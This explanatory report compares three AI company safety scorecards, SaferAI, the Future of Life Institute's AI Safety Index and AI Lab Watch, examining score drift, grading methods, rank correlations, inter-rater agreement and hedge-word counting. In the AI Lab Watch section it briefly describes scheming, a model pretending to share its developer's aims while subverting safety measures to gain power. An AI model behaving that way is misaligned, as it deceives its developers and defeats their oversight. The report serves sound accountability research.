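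By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only frameworks and using the present scale of 0% to 100%, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The paper followed in December 2025 and has since gone through several revisions.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | Paper, latest version | New framework text between July 2025 and the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highest of six | 35% | 34% | No |
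| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% | No |
| Meta | "Very weak" | 22% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Weak" | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% | Yes |

MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) states that Meta's score "improved" from 14% to 22% in a year. The two scores aren't comparable because they describe different sets of documents, even though the old scale converts easily to the new one (0.7 out of 5 is 14%). Meta may well have improved, since it published its framework between the two editions, in February 2025, but the eight-point difference doesn't measure by how much.

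The same problem affects claims about companies that went down. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place in July 2025, but this could have happened without either company changing anything, because SaferAI had stopped giving credit for system cards and research papers. A company that does a lot of safety research and makes few firm promises would lose the most from that decision.

The July 2025 scores and the paper's scores are easier to compare because they share a scale and a scope. Even so, a one-point change could come from rounding alone. For example, Anthropic's score falls from 35% to 34% if we use the paper's main table, but a more detailed table in the appendix gives 35%.

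These ratings are out of date, since the Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest update to July 2026. By then, Anthropic had replaced the policy that the paper scored, and OpenAI had published a second framework. Before comparing the 2026 scores with the older ones, readers should check which document SaferAI used for each company and whether it kept the same criteria and weights.

### When the score changes but the text does not

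Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% in July 2025 to 23% in the paper. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the study, so the drop came from SaferAI's scorers reading Meta's same document differently.

Most of the fall was in risk modelling, where a company sets out step by step how its models could cause harm. In the July scores published by the Future of Life Institute, Meta had 90% for publishing its risk models and 75% for defining its method precisely. In the paper, it has 50% for each.

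The other two companies with unchanged frameworks in both sets of scores make it possible to estimate how large this drift is.

| Company | Covering known risks | Risk modelling | Whole dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% to 38% | 41% to 29% | 28% to 26% |
| OpenAI | 30% to 63% | 36% to 18% | 27% to 32% |
| Meta | 13% to 18% | 69% to 41% | 33% to 23% |

Seven risk identification criteria appear in both lists, which gives 21 pairs of scores for the three companies. Fifteen of the 21 scores changed, and the average change across all 21 was about 17 points. This is a small sample from one dimension, but the changes are large given that the documents stayed the same.

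All three companies gained on covering known risks and lost on risk modelling, so SaferAI seems to have become more generous in scoring the first and stricter in scoring the second. Because the shift affected all three companies and not just Meta, comparisons between companies within one edition are still reasonable, but comparisons over time are unreliable. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their methodology fixed so that others can track progress, but a fixed scale is not enough for that if the scorers' standards change.

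The list of criteria also changed slightly. Risk identification had twelve items in July 2025 and has nine in the paper, mainly because SaferAI merged several about the search for unknown risks. This made almost no difference to the scores of these three companies, which had all scored 3% or less on that subject.

Overall scores can hide the drift. Meta lost ten points on risk identification but only one point overall. Its governance score stayed at 15%, so gains in the other two dimensions must have offset most of that loss.

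The paper also shows signs of a further rescoring. In its text, OpenAI and Meta both score 50% for their commitments to pause development, but in the appendix OpenAI scores 25% and Meta 75%. The appendix probably preserves an older set of scores, because the text's scores produce the main table's results for risk analysis, 28% for OpenAI and 27% for Meta. The same team produced both sets of scores from the same documents, and they differ on commitments that matter a great deal.

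The score changes for xAI and Google DeepMind may reflect both new wording and new scoring. xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5% to 22% after it replaced its draft with a final framework. That rise is larger than any change among the three companies whose text stayed the same, so at least part of it probably reflects the new text. Google DeepMind's rise from 17% to 22% is no larger than that of OpenAI, whose text did not change, so new scoring alone could explain it.

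When a company updated its framework during the study, SaferAI rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. A reliable time series would also require the same people to score the old and new versions together, preferably without knowing which is which, and to include a few frameworks that haven't changed. If the unchanged frameworks' scores shift by five points, a five-point change in a revised framework's score is not evidence that the revision caused it.

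## Grading by a panel of experts: the Future of Life Institute AI Safety Index

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts for a single letter grade on each company's safety framework, then averages that grade with five others on different kinds of safety work. The result is easy to read but hard to trace back to anything a company wrote. SaferAI's researchers, by contrast, give each framework 65 scores and publish a reason for each one.

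The Institute also campaigns on AI. Time reports that its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large-scale AI training drew 30,000 signatures. The Institute says it wants the index to put companies under "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### How the panel grades a company

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider |
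|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
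| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure of system prompts, incident reporting, lobbying |

The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a company survey. They arranged it in grading sheets, with a column for each company and a row for each topic. On June 3, they sent the sheets to seven reviewers: six academics and the president of Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation.

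Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise on a scale from A+ to F. They graded each domain as a whole, and the Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within it. One reviewer could therefore base the grade for a company's framework mostly on thresholds, while another based it mostly on who makes decisions. The grading sheets define each letter by an absolute standard, so in principle every company could earn an A.

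The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential. In the December 2025 edition, the Institute gave reviewers ten days and required at least three grades for each domain. The July 2026 edition states no minimum.

### Why the letters do not reproduce the overall score

The Institute converts letters to numbers using the American grade-point system, in which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six letters in July 2026, in the order of the table above, were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Their average is:

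(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

Anthropic's published score is 2.66, and rounding probably explains the difference. In the December 2025 edition, the Institute printed a numerical score beside every domain letter, and in all 48 pairs the letter matches the score rounded down to a grade value. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) for its safety framework with a score of 2.65, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). The average of its six numerical scores in that edition matches its published overall score of 2.67, whereas its letter grades average 2.50.

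The July 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, so readers can't see differences within a grade. Under the same rounding rule, a B- could be any score from 2.70 to just under 3.00. A small drop in score can also lower a company's grade, as when OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade went from a C+ to a C. The 2026 report's table lists the C, which follows the rounding rule, but its text describes 2.28 as a C+.

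### The part that bears on specificity

The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also supplied some of the evidence, but the panel does its own grading.

Risk analysis and evaluation comes closest to measuring specificity. The Institute defines it as whether companies turn their risk tolerances into "concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". This definition covers precision, because the thresholds must be measurable, and part of completeness, because each must trigger a response. The grading sheet describes the five companies that have frameworks as follows.

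| Company | Main text on the sheet | How it expresses thresholds | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 3.2 (April 2026) and FCF (March 2026) | In words, with a partly numerical test for automated research | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | In words, with one more numerical threshold for AI research | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | In words throughout | C |
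| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Partly by benchmark results for cyberattacks and loss of control; no specific thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | C- |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Numbers for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, not tied to particular safeguards | D |

xAI uses numbers in both of its main risk areas and has the lowest grade of the five. The reviewers had a good reason for this. They found that xAI names nobody to make decisions and no body to audit or oversee them, which leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Google DeepMind has no numerical thresholds, but its grade is a full letter higher than xAI's. Anyone who used these grades to rank companies by how precise their thresholds are would get the order badly wrong.

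The sheets can also hide weak wording, because the staff paraphrase much of the companies' text. For example, the staff write that xAI's framework "has set quantitative thresholds" but omit its opening description of thresholds that xAI "may utilize". A reviewer who relied on the sheet without following the link to the original would miss the hedge.

### What else goes into a framework grade

The description of each letter grade combines several qualities. A framework earns a C if it covers risks and safeguards but "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". A company with clear thresholds but no governance detail could therefore get the same grade as one with detailed governance but vague thresholds.

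If every reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, and a company rewrote its thresholds well enough to raise its risk analysis from a D to a B with all of them, its framework grade would rise by half a point and its overall score by only 0.08. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since each reviewer chooses their own weights and nobody outside the Institute knows them.

The grades also reflect stringency. In July 2026, the panel criticised Anthropic and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, yet both received better framework grades than in December 2025. Other changes may explain this. Anthropic had also promised that a third party would review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures, and Meta had described its risk modelling in more detail. Anthropic's commitments became weaker in one respect and easier to verify in another, but a single letter grade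 can't show both changes.

Reviewers also consider evidence from outside the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, have no framework but each got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

A company's reputation may also affect its grades. The sheets name the companies, and every reviewer receives the evidence for all six domains, including lawsuits and military contracts. In December 2025, Anthropic had the best score in every domain. It may have been better in all of them, or a good impression in one may have raised its grades in others, and the published scores fit both explanations. Reviewers could test for a reputation effect by grading some frameworks with the company names removed, though an expert would probably recognise many of them.

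### Four editions

The Institute has published the index four times. The table below gives overall grades and scores, along with Safety Frameworks grades for three editions. The earliest figures come from the Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the July 2025 scores come from that edition's scorecard.

| Company | Dec 2024 overall | Dec 2024 framework | July 2025 overall | Dec 2025 overall | Dec 2025 framework | July 2026 overall | July 2026 framework |
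|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | D+ | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | D- | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | D- | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C+ | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | F (0.65) | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | F | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | D+ | F (0.65) | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- | D- (0.88) | D- |
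| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F | F (0.47) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | D- (0.98) | F | D- (0.87) | D- |

Mistral entered in July 2026 with the lowest overall score, 0.33, and an F for Safety Frameworks.

The Institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. The indicators have been largely stable across the last three editions, but the first edition's differed more, and the panel has changed with every edition.

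| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Changes from the edition before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | First edition |
| July 2025 | 34 | 7 | 6 | DeepSeek enters; Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave the panel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joins |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | Alibaba Cloud enters; Sharon Li and Yi Zeng join; new background on Chinese regulation and the EU Code |
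| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | Mistral enters; Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leave and Robert Trager joins; new background on US state laws |

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) lists the reviewers for the July 2025 edition. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. Some domains have as few as three reviewers, and replacing one of the three with someone a full letter stricter would lower the average by 0.33, about one step on the scale.

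In December 2025, the Institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack and adopted a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments. These changes would bring the total to 36, not 35, so the account of them probably leaves something out. In July 2026, the Institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on serious incidents and military use. These affect overall scores but not the framework grades.

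The scale has stayed the same. The Institute's web page for July 2026 lists values only for whole letter grades, but companies still receive pluses and minuses, and the scores are consistent with the full scale.

These changes make some of the apparent trends doubtful. All six companies in the first edition had better framework grades a year later. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in 2025, which explains their higher grades. But Anthropic rose from a D+ to a C+ after revising its policy only twice, both times without changing the main version number. The new panel and the shorter list of indicators may account for much of that rise.

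Between July and December 2025, overall scores rose sharply for Z.ai (by 0.50) and DeepSeek (by 0.65), though neither company published a framework in those months. In December, the Institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. This probably made the comparison fairer, but the scores may have risen more because reviewers had new information than because the companies changed what they were doing.

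xAI provides a useful check, because its framework did not change between the last two editions. Its framework score was 1.50 in December 2025, and a D in July 2026 means that it fell to below 1.30. The panel's membership or standards may have shifted. Another possibility is the company survey, which the Institute uses as evidence on safety teams within this domain. xAI answered the survey in 2025 and not in 2026, so it may have lost marks in a domain about published frameworks for not returning a questionnaire.

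xAI's overall score fell much further, by 0.52. The framework grade accounts for at most 0.08 of that, since it makes up a sixth of the total and fell by no more than half a point. The headline finding that "xAI deteriorates" is therefore mostly about other things.

### What the panel found in the wording

The written findings are more informative about specificity than the grades are. The Institute says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth".

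The dates on the grading sheet support only part of this. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new texts in spring 2026, but the texts listed for OpenAI and xAI are from 2025, before the previous edition. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, shortly before the deadline for evidence, but the sheet does not list it among the frameworks. The panel therefore had both Anthropic's voluntary and compliance texts, but only OpenAI's voluntary one. This makes the one-step gap between the two companies' framework grades harder to interpret.

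Thresholds remain the main weakness. In December 2025, the Institute described them as typically "qualitative, vague, or not tied to measurable risk". Seven months later, it reported that they were still rarely quantitative, which left outsiders little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It advised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and xAI, which already has some numerical thresholds, to tie them to binding safeguards. No company has yet satisfied the panel that its thresholds are both measurable and binding.

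The reviewers also noticed where it was unclear who had the power to act. The Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's framework names who decides, but lets the company's leadership overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The first problem makes a commitment incomplete, while the second concerns how strict it is, because a reader can tell who has the power but may object to that arrangement.

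The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making those pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Limits and responses

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also warns that focusing on documented practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

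Keeping individual grades confidential adds to that last problem, because outsiders can't calculate inter-rater agreement. A C could mean that four reviewers all gave a C, or that two gave an A and two an F. The first would be a fairly solid judgement, while the second would mean the experts had no shared view of the framework. The Institute could publish the spread of grades for each domain without naming anyone.

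The Institute's role as a campaigner also conflicts with its role as a grader. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company completed the Institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. That share is small, and neither indicator counts toward the framework grade, but a company that disagrees with the Institute's politics could fairly object to its overall score.

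Some of the published criticism comes from the panel. One reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". In the December 2025 edition, two reviewers questioned whether companies should get credit for supporting outside research when they release model weights, since releasing them might do more harm than good.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply to the index's survey. Meta answered this time, after not answering in December 2025. The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores, but this doesn't show that answering raises a grade, because companies that do more safety work may be more willing to describe it.

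## AI Lab Watch and why the three scorecards disagree

AI Lab Watch is the website of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. He lists actions that he thinks AI developers should take to avert extreme risks, and scores each developer on public evidence that it takes them. SaferAI rates the promises in a developer's framework, while AI Lab Watch mostly rates conduct. A developer with well-written promises and little safety work should therefore score better with SaferAI than with AI Lab Watch, and at least one company does.

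### One researcher's scorecard

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024, he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me" (*Introducing AI Lab Watch*, 2024). He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on September 15, 2025, so the scores predate the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta issued in 2026.

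The rebuilt scorecard has seven categories. Stein-Perlman weights them by how much they currently matter for safety and how much the evidence reveals about a company. The table gives the scores AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on July 13, 2025, but omits Microsoft (3% overall) and DeepSeek (1%).

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
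| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Risk assessment mainly means testing models for dangerous capabilities. A model schemes if it pretends to share its developer's aims and subverts safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting a model's weights and code even from the world's most capable hacking organisations.

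Under this standard, a precise description of ordinary security can score close to zero, even if it would score well with SaferAI. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for describing in detail how it protects model weights. AI Lab Watch did not rate Amazon, but it gave Anthropic only 3% and Google DeepMind only 5% for security, because Stein-Perlman was looking for preparations against a top-priority attack.

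Stein-Perlman writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he told readers that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that more conservative alternatives would convey less. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find the categories where companies differ most. Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

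Lindström's question is fair. SaferAI defines its seven values in words, but Anthropic's 27% means only that Stein-Perlman judged that the company had earned about a quarter of the available credit. Such scores are precise enough to show a large gap, such as 44% against 1% for risk assessment, but not to distinguish companies a few points apart.

### Do the test results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman also built a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, where he examined whether companies' test results justify the conclusions the companies draw from them. He announced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) and last updated it on September 1, 2025.

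OpenAI's biology tests are an example. In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with a known biological threat, and so still below the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning it would soon be too easy to measure further progress. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how these results led to its conclusion, or what result would have changed it. Stein-Perlman argues that, judging by the scores, o3 seems to have had dangerous capabilities.

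OpenAI may have had good reasons. A model can answer questions better than an expert and still fail to help a novice complete the practical work. But outsiders can't assess reasons that OpenAI did not publish. The report on o3 could have defined "meaningful" precisely by stating which scores would count as crossing the threshold.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman finds similar gaps at two other companies. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. A reader can therefore find dozens of numbers in a system card without learning what result the company would treat as dangerous.

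A numerical threshold means little unless the company also specifies how to measure the score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts at each task instead of one. If the threshold were 0.5, the model would fall below it with one attempt per task and above it with several.

One reader objected that this kind of criticism is circular, because somebody first has to decide what a good test is. That is a problem when judging the quality of the tests, but it matters less for Stein-Perlman's main complaint, which a company could answer by saying in advance what result would change its mind.

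According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their position and were saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their safety claims therefore depended partly on deployment safeguards, for which their frameworks set almost no numerical targets.

### What a record of conduct adds

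AI Lab Watch's scores are a poor guide to how firmly companies word their commitments. Meta scores 0% for planning, even though its framework states that the company "will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. The site lists companies' commitments on a separate page, *AI companies' commitments*, which Stein-Perlman notes is "not connected to the scorecard".

Tracking conduct does help with verifiability, because a promise that outsiders could check is of little use until somebody checks it. On February 10, 2025, xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version of its policy "within three months". The promise is hedged by the word "planned", but it has an actor, an action and a deadline. Stein-Perlman could therefore point out in his announcement of AISafetyClaims.org that no update had appeared. If xAI had promised an update "in due course", he would have had no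 missed deadline to report. xAI published its final framework that August.

### The three scorecards side by side

| | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Commitments in safety frameworks | Safety practices in six domains, one of them frameworks | Actions to avert extreme risks |
| Who rates | Two researchers score and two review | Seven outside experts in the latest edition | One researcher |
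| Weights | Fixed, for 65 criteria | Equal for the six domains; reviewers choose their own within each | Fixed, for seven categories |
| Evidence | Frameworks only | Public documents, press reports and a company survey | Public information |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| First published | October 2024 | December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Latest update | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 |

Only SaferAI's overall score depends entirely on what companies wrote in their frameworks.

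### Meta and Google DeepMind

The scorecards disagree most sharply about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's paper gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. (Google DeepMind's score was 21% on July 13, 2025.)

Stelling and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the other scorecards give credit for research and system cards, and SaferAI does not. The second is that Meta makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". That phrase does not commit the company to an update or specify who would decide that one was necessary.

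Most of the gap comes from differences in what the scorecards cover. Multiplying AI Lab Watch's category scores by their weights shows that risk assessment contributes 7.6 points of Google DeepMind's 16-point lead and safety research 3.9, together 70% of the lead. Most of the evidence for both categories is in system cards and research papers, which SaferAI does not count.

The explanation from wording fits SaferAI's numbers less well. Risk modelling belongs to risk identification, where Meta leads by only one point, and monitoring belongs to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads by seven. Meta comes out ahead because of risk analysis (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 11%). Its overall lead is only one point, which is best read as a tie. That leaves the question of how Meta can tie with Google DeepMind on paper when Stein-Perlman puts it so far behind in practice.

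Microsoft shows the same pattern. It scores two points below Google DeepMind in SaferAI's paper and 18 points below it on AI Lab Watch. A company can apparently write a framework of average quality for the industry without doing much of the work that Stein-Perlman looks for.

However, scope can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Safety Index also grades frameworks separately, on SaferAI's four dimensions. In December 2025, its panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a full letter apart, while SaferAI scored the two almost the same. The panel may have given more weight to safeguards, where SaferAI also scores Google DeepMind higher. Or it may have graded Google DeepMind's framework generously because it knew about the company's other safety work.

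### How closely the rankings match

All three scorecards cover five of the same companies, and their dates are closest in July 2025.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
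| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n companies, the formula is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks. SaferAI and the Safety Index differ by two places on Meta and by one each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so the sum of d² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The other pairs work the same way:

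- SaferAI and the Safety Index: 0.7
- SaferAI and AI Lab Watch: 0.7
- The Safety Index and AI Lab Watch: 0.8

With only five companies, even correlations this high could be due to chance. Of the 120 ways to rank five companies, 14 (12%) have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, and eight (7%) have a correlation of at least 0.8. None of the three results is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

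The correlations are also sensitive to small changes in scores and to the choice of companies. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind just above Meta instead of two points below, both of its correlations would have been 0.9. The Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also rated DeepSeek, and both put it below these five. Including it raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.89, although their rankings of the other five differ as much as before.

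### Why agreement is weak confirmation

The three scorecards are not independent, so agreement among them is less convincing. The Safety Index's framework grades rest partly on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. For the Existential Safety domain, the Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research and adds newer papers and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover.

The Institute's reviewers can still reach different conclusions from the same material. But if SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a framework, the reviewers might never see it, and both scorecards would contain the same mistake. The Institute also published SaferAI's scores in its July 2025 edition, which is the one used in the table above. If the reviewers saw those scores before grading, that could have brought the two rankings closer together.

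Agreement among the scorecards also doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since a company that hides a serious problem could score well on all three.

### Would independent raters agree?

The scorecards measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much of their disagreement comes from raters' judgement. A test of inter-rater agreement, in which several people apply the same criteria to the same text, could show this.

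Suppose two people each label 100 commitments as specific or vague. They both call 70 vague and 10 specific. Of the other 20, each calls 10 vague that the other calls specific. They agree on 80%, which sounds impressive. But each of them called 80 commitments vague, so if they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, compares their improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

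(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the 80% figure greatly overstates how well these two raters agreed. Correcting for chance is especially important for safety frameworks because so many of the scores are close to zero, and two careless raters who gave almost everything a zero would agree most of the time.

SaferAI's ratings would need weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 0% and 10% as less serious than one between 0% and 90%. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the Safety Index better because it works with more than two raters and allows for reviewers who did not grade every domain. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.8 before relying on a set of ratings.

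None of the three scorecards comes with such a figure. SaferAI's reviewers worked from existing scores, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' separate grades confidential. AI Lab Watch has only one rater, Stein-Perlman, who could at most have scored the same evidence again some months later to see how much his scores changed.

SaferAI rescored three frameworks that had not changed, and most of their risk identification scores came out different. This is the closest thing to a test so far, but SaferAI did both rounds of scoring. People outside the organisation would probably disagree with its scores more often than it disagreed with its own.

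A proper test would need only two outside researchers, who could practise on one framework and then separately score three others without seeing SaferAI's results. With 65 criteria, this would produce 195 pairs of scores. The researchers should calculate their agreement before discussing any scores, and report it separately for different kinds of criteria. They would probably agree more often about whether a company names an encryption standard than about whether it has a strong safety culture.

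One of the three frameworks should be G42's, because SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write it and then ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI discloses its role, and there is no evidence that it inflated the score, but scores from outsiders would show whether G42 deserves its rank.

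## Counting hedges and quantified thresholds in the text

SaferAI gave Meta and xAI both 50% for their commitments to pause development, although Meta writes that it "will stop" and xAI that it "may" shut a system down. Software that counts such words would distinguish the two and produce the same count on every run, whereas SaferAI's scores changed even for frameworks that stayed the same.

Researchers developed these counting methods on other kinds of text, mainly the annual reports (10-Ks) that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Evidence that the methods work in finance applies only partly to safety frameworks.

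### The measures

The hedge rate is the number of hedges per 1,000 words:

1,000 × hedges / total words.

The modal ratio is the number of weak modal words, which express possibility, divided by the number of strong ones, which express necessity. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) contains the best-known lists, with 27 weak words, including "could", "might" and "possibly", and 19 strong words, including "must", "will" and "always". In the paper's sample of annual reports, weak modals made up 0.43% of all words and strong ones 0.26%, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is undefined when a text has no strong modals, which can happen in short texts. Using weak modals as a share of all modals (62% in these reports) avoids the problem.

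The third measure is the share of thresholds that are fully quantified:

thresholds with a number, a unit and a measurement method / all thresholds.

The measurement method matters because the same model can get very different scores on the same test, as Google DeepMind's recalculated result on AI research showed. A person has to do this count because software that finds numbers can't reliably identify which ones belong to thresholds.

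A broader measure needs no such judgement. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) uses software to count seven kinds of specific term: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. It then divides the count by the total number of words. A company that names Microsoft as the supplier to its China business therefore scores higher than one that mentions only a supplier and a region.

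### From a document to a count

1. Clean the text. Loughran and McDonald's *Internet Appendix for "When is a Liability not a Liability?"* (2011) describes how they removed images, web formatting, attached exhibits and any table in which more than a quarter of the characters were digits. They then kept only strings of two or more letters. This works for hedges but would delete many thresholds, so the search for numbers needs a second copy with its tables and digits intact.
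2. Split the text into sentences. Bulleted lists need care, because a line such as "we may:" followed by five bullets contains one hedge that weakens five commitments.
3. Match the word lists. The *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) builds on a base list of single words, so a scorer has to add phrases such as "where appropriate", "aim to" and "if deemed necessary". It helps to count different kinds of hedge separately, as Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, did with four groups of hedges in AI models' answers.
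4. Handle negation. Loughran and McDonald did this only for positive words, by looking for "not", "never" and four similar words among the three words before each match. With modals, the "not" usually comes afterwards. "Will not deploy" is as firm as "will deploy", but "will not necessarily deploy" promises nothing.
5. Set aside text that isn't the developer's own promise, such as quotations from laws or the recommendations to the whole industry in Anthropic's RSP 3.0.
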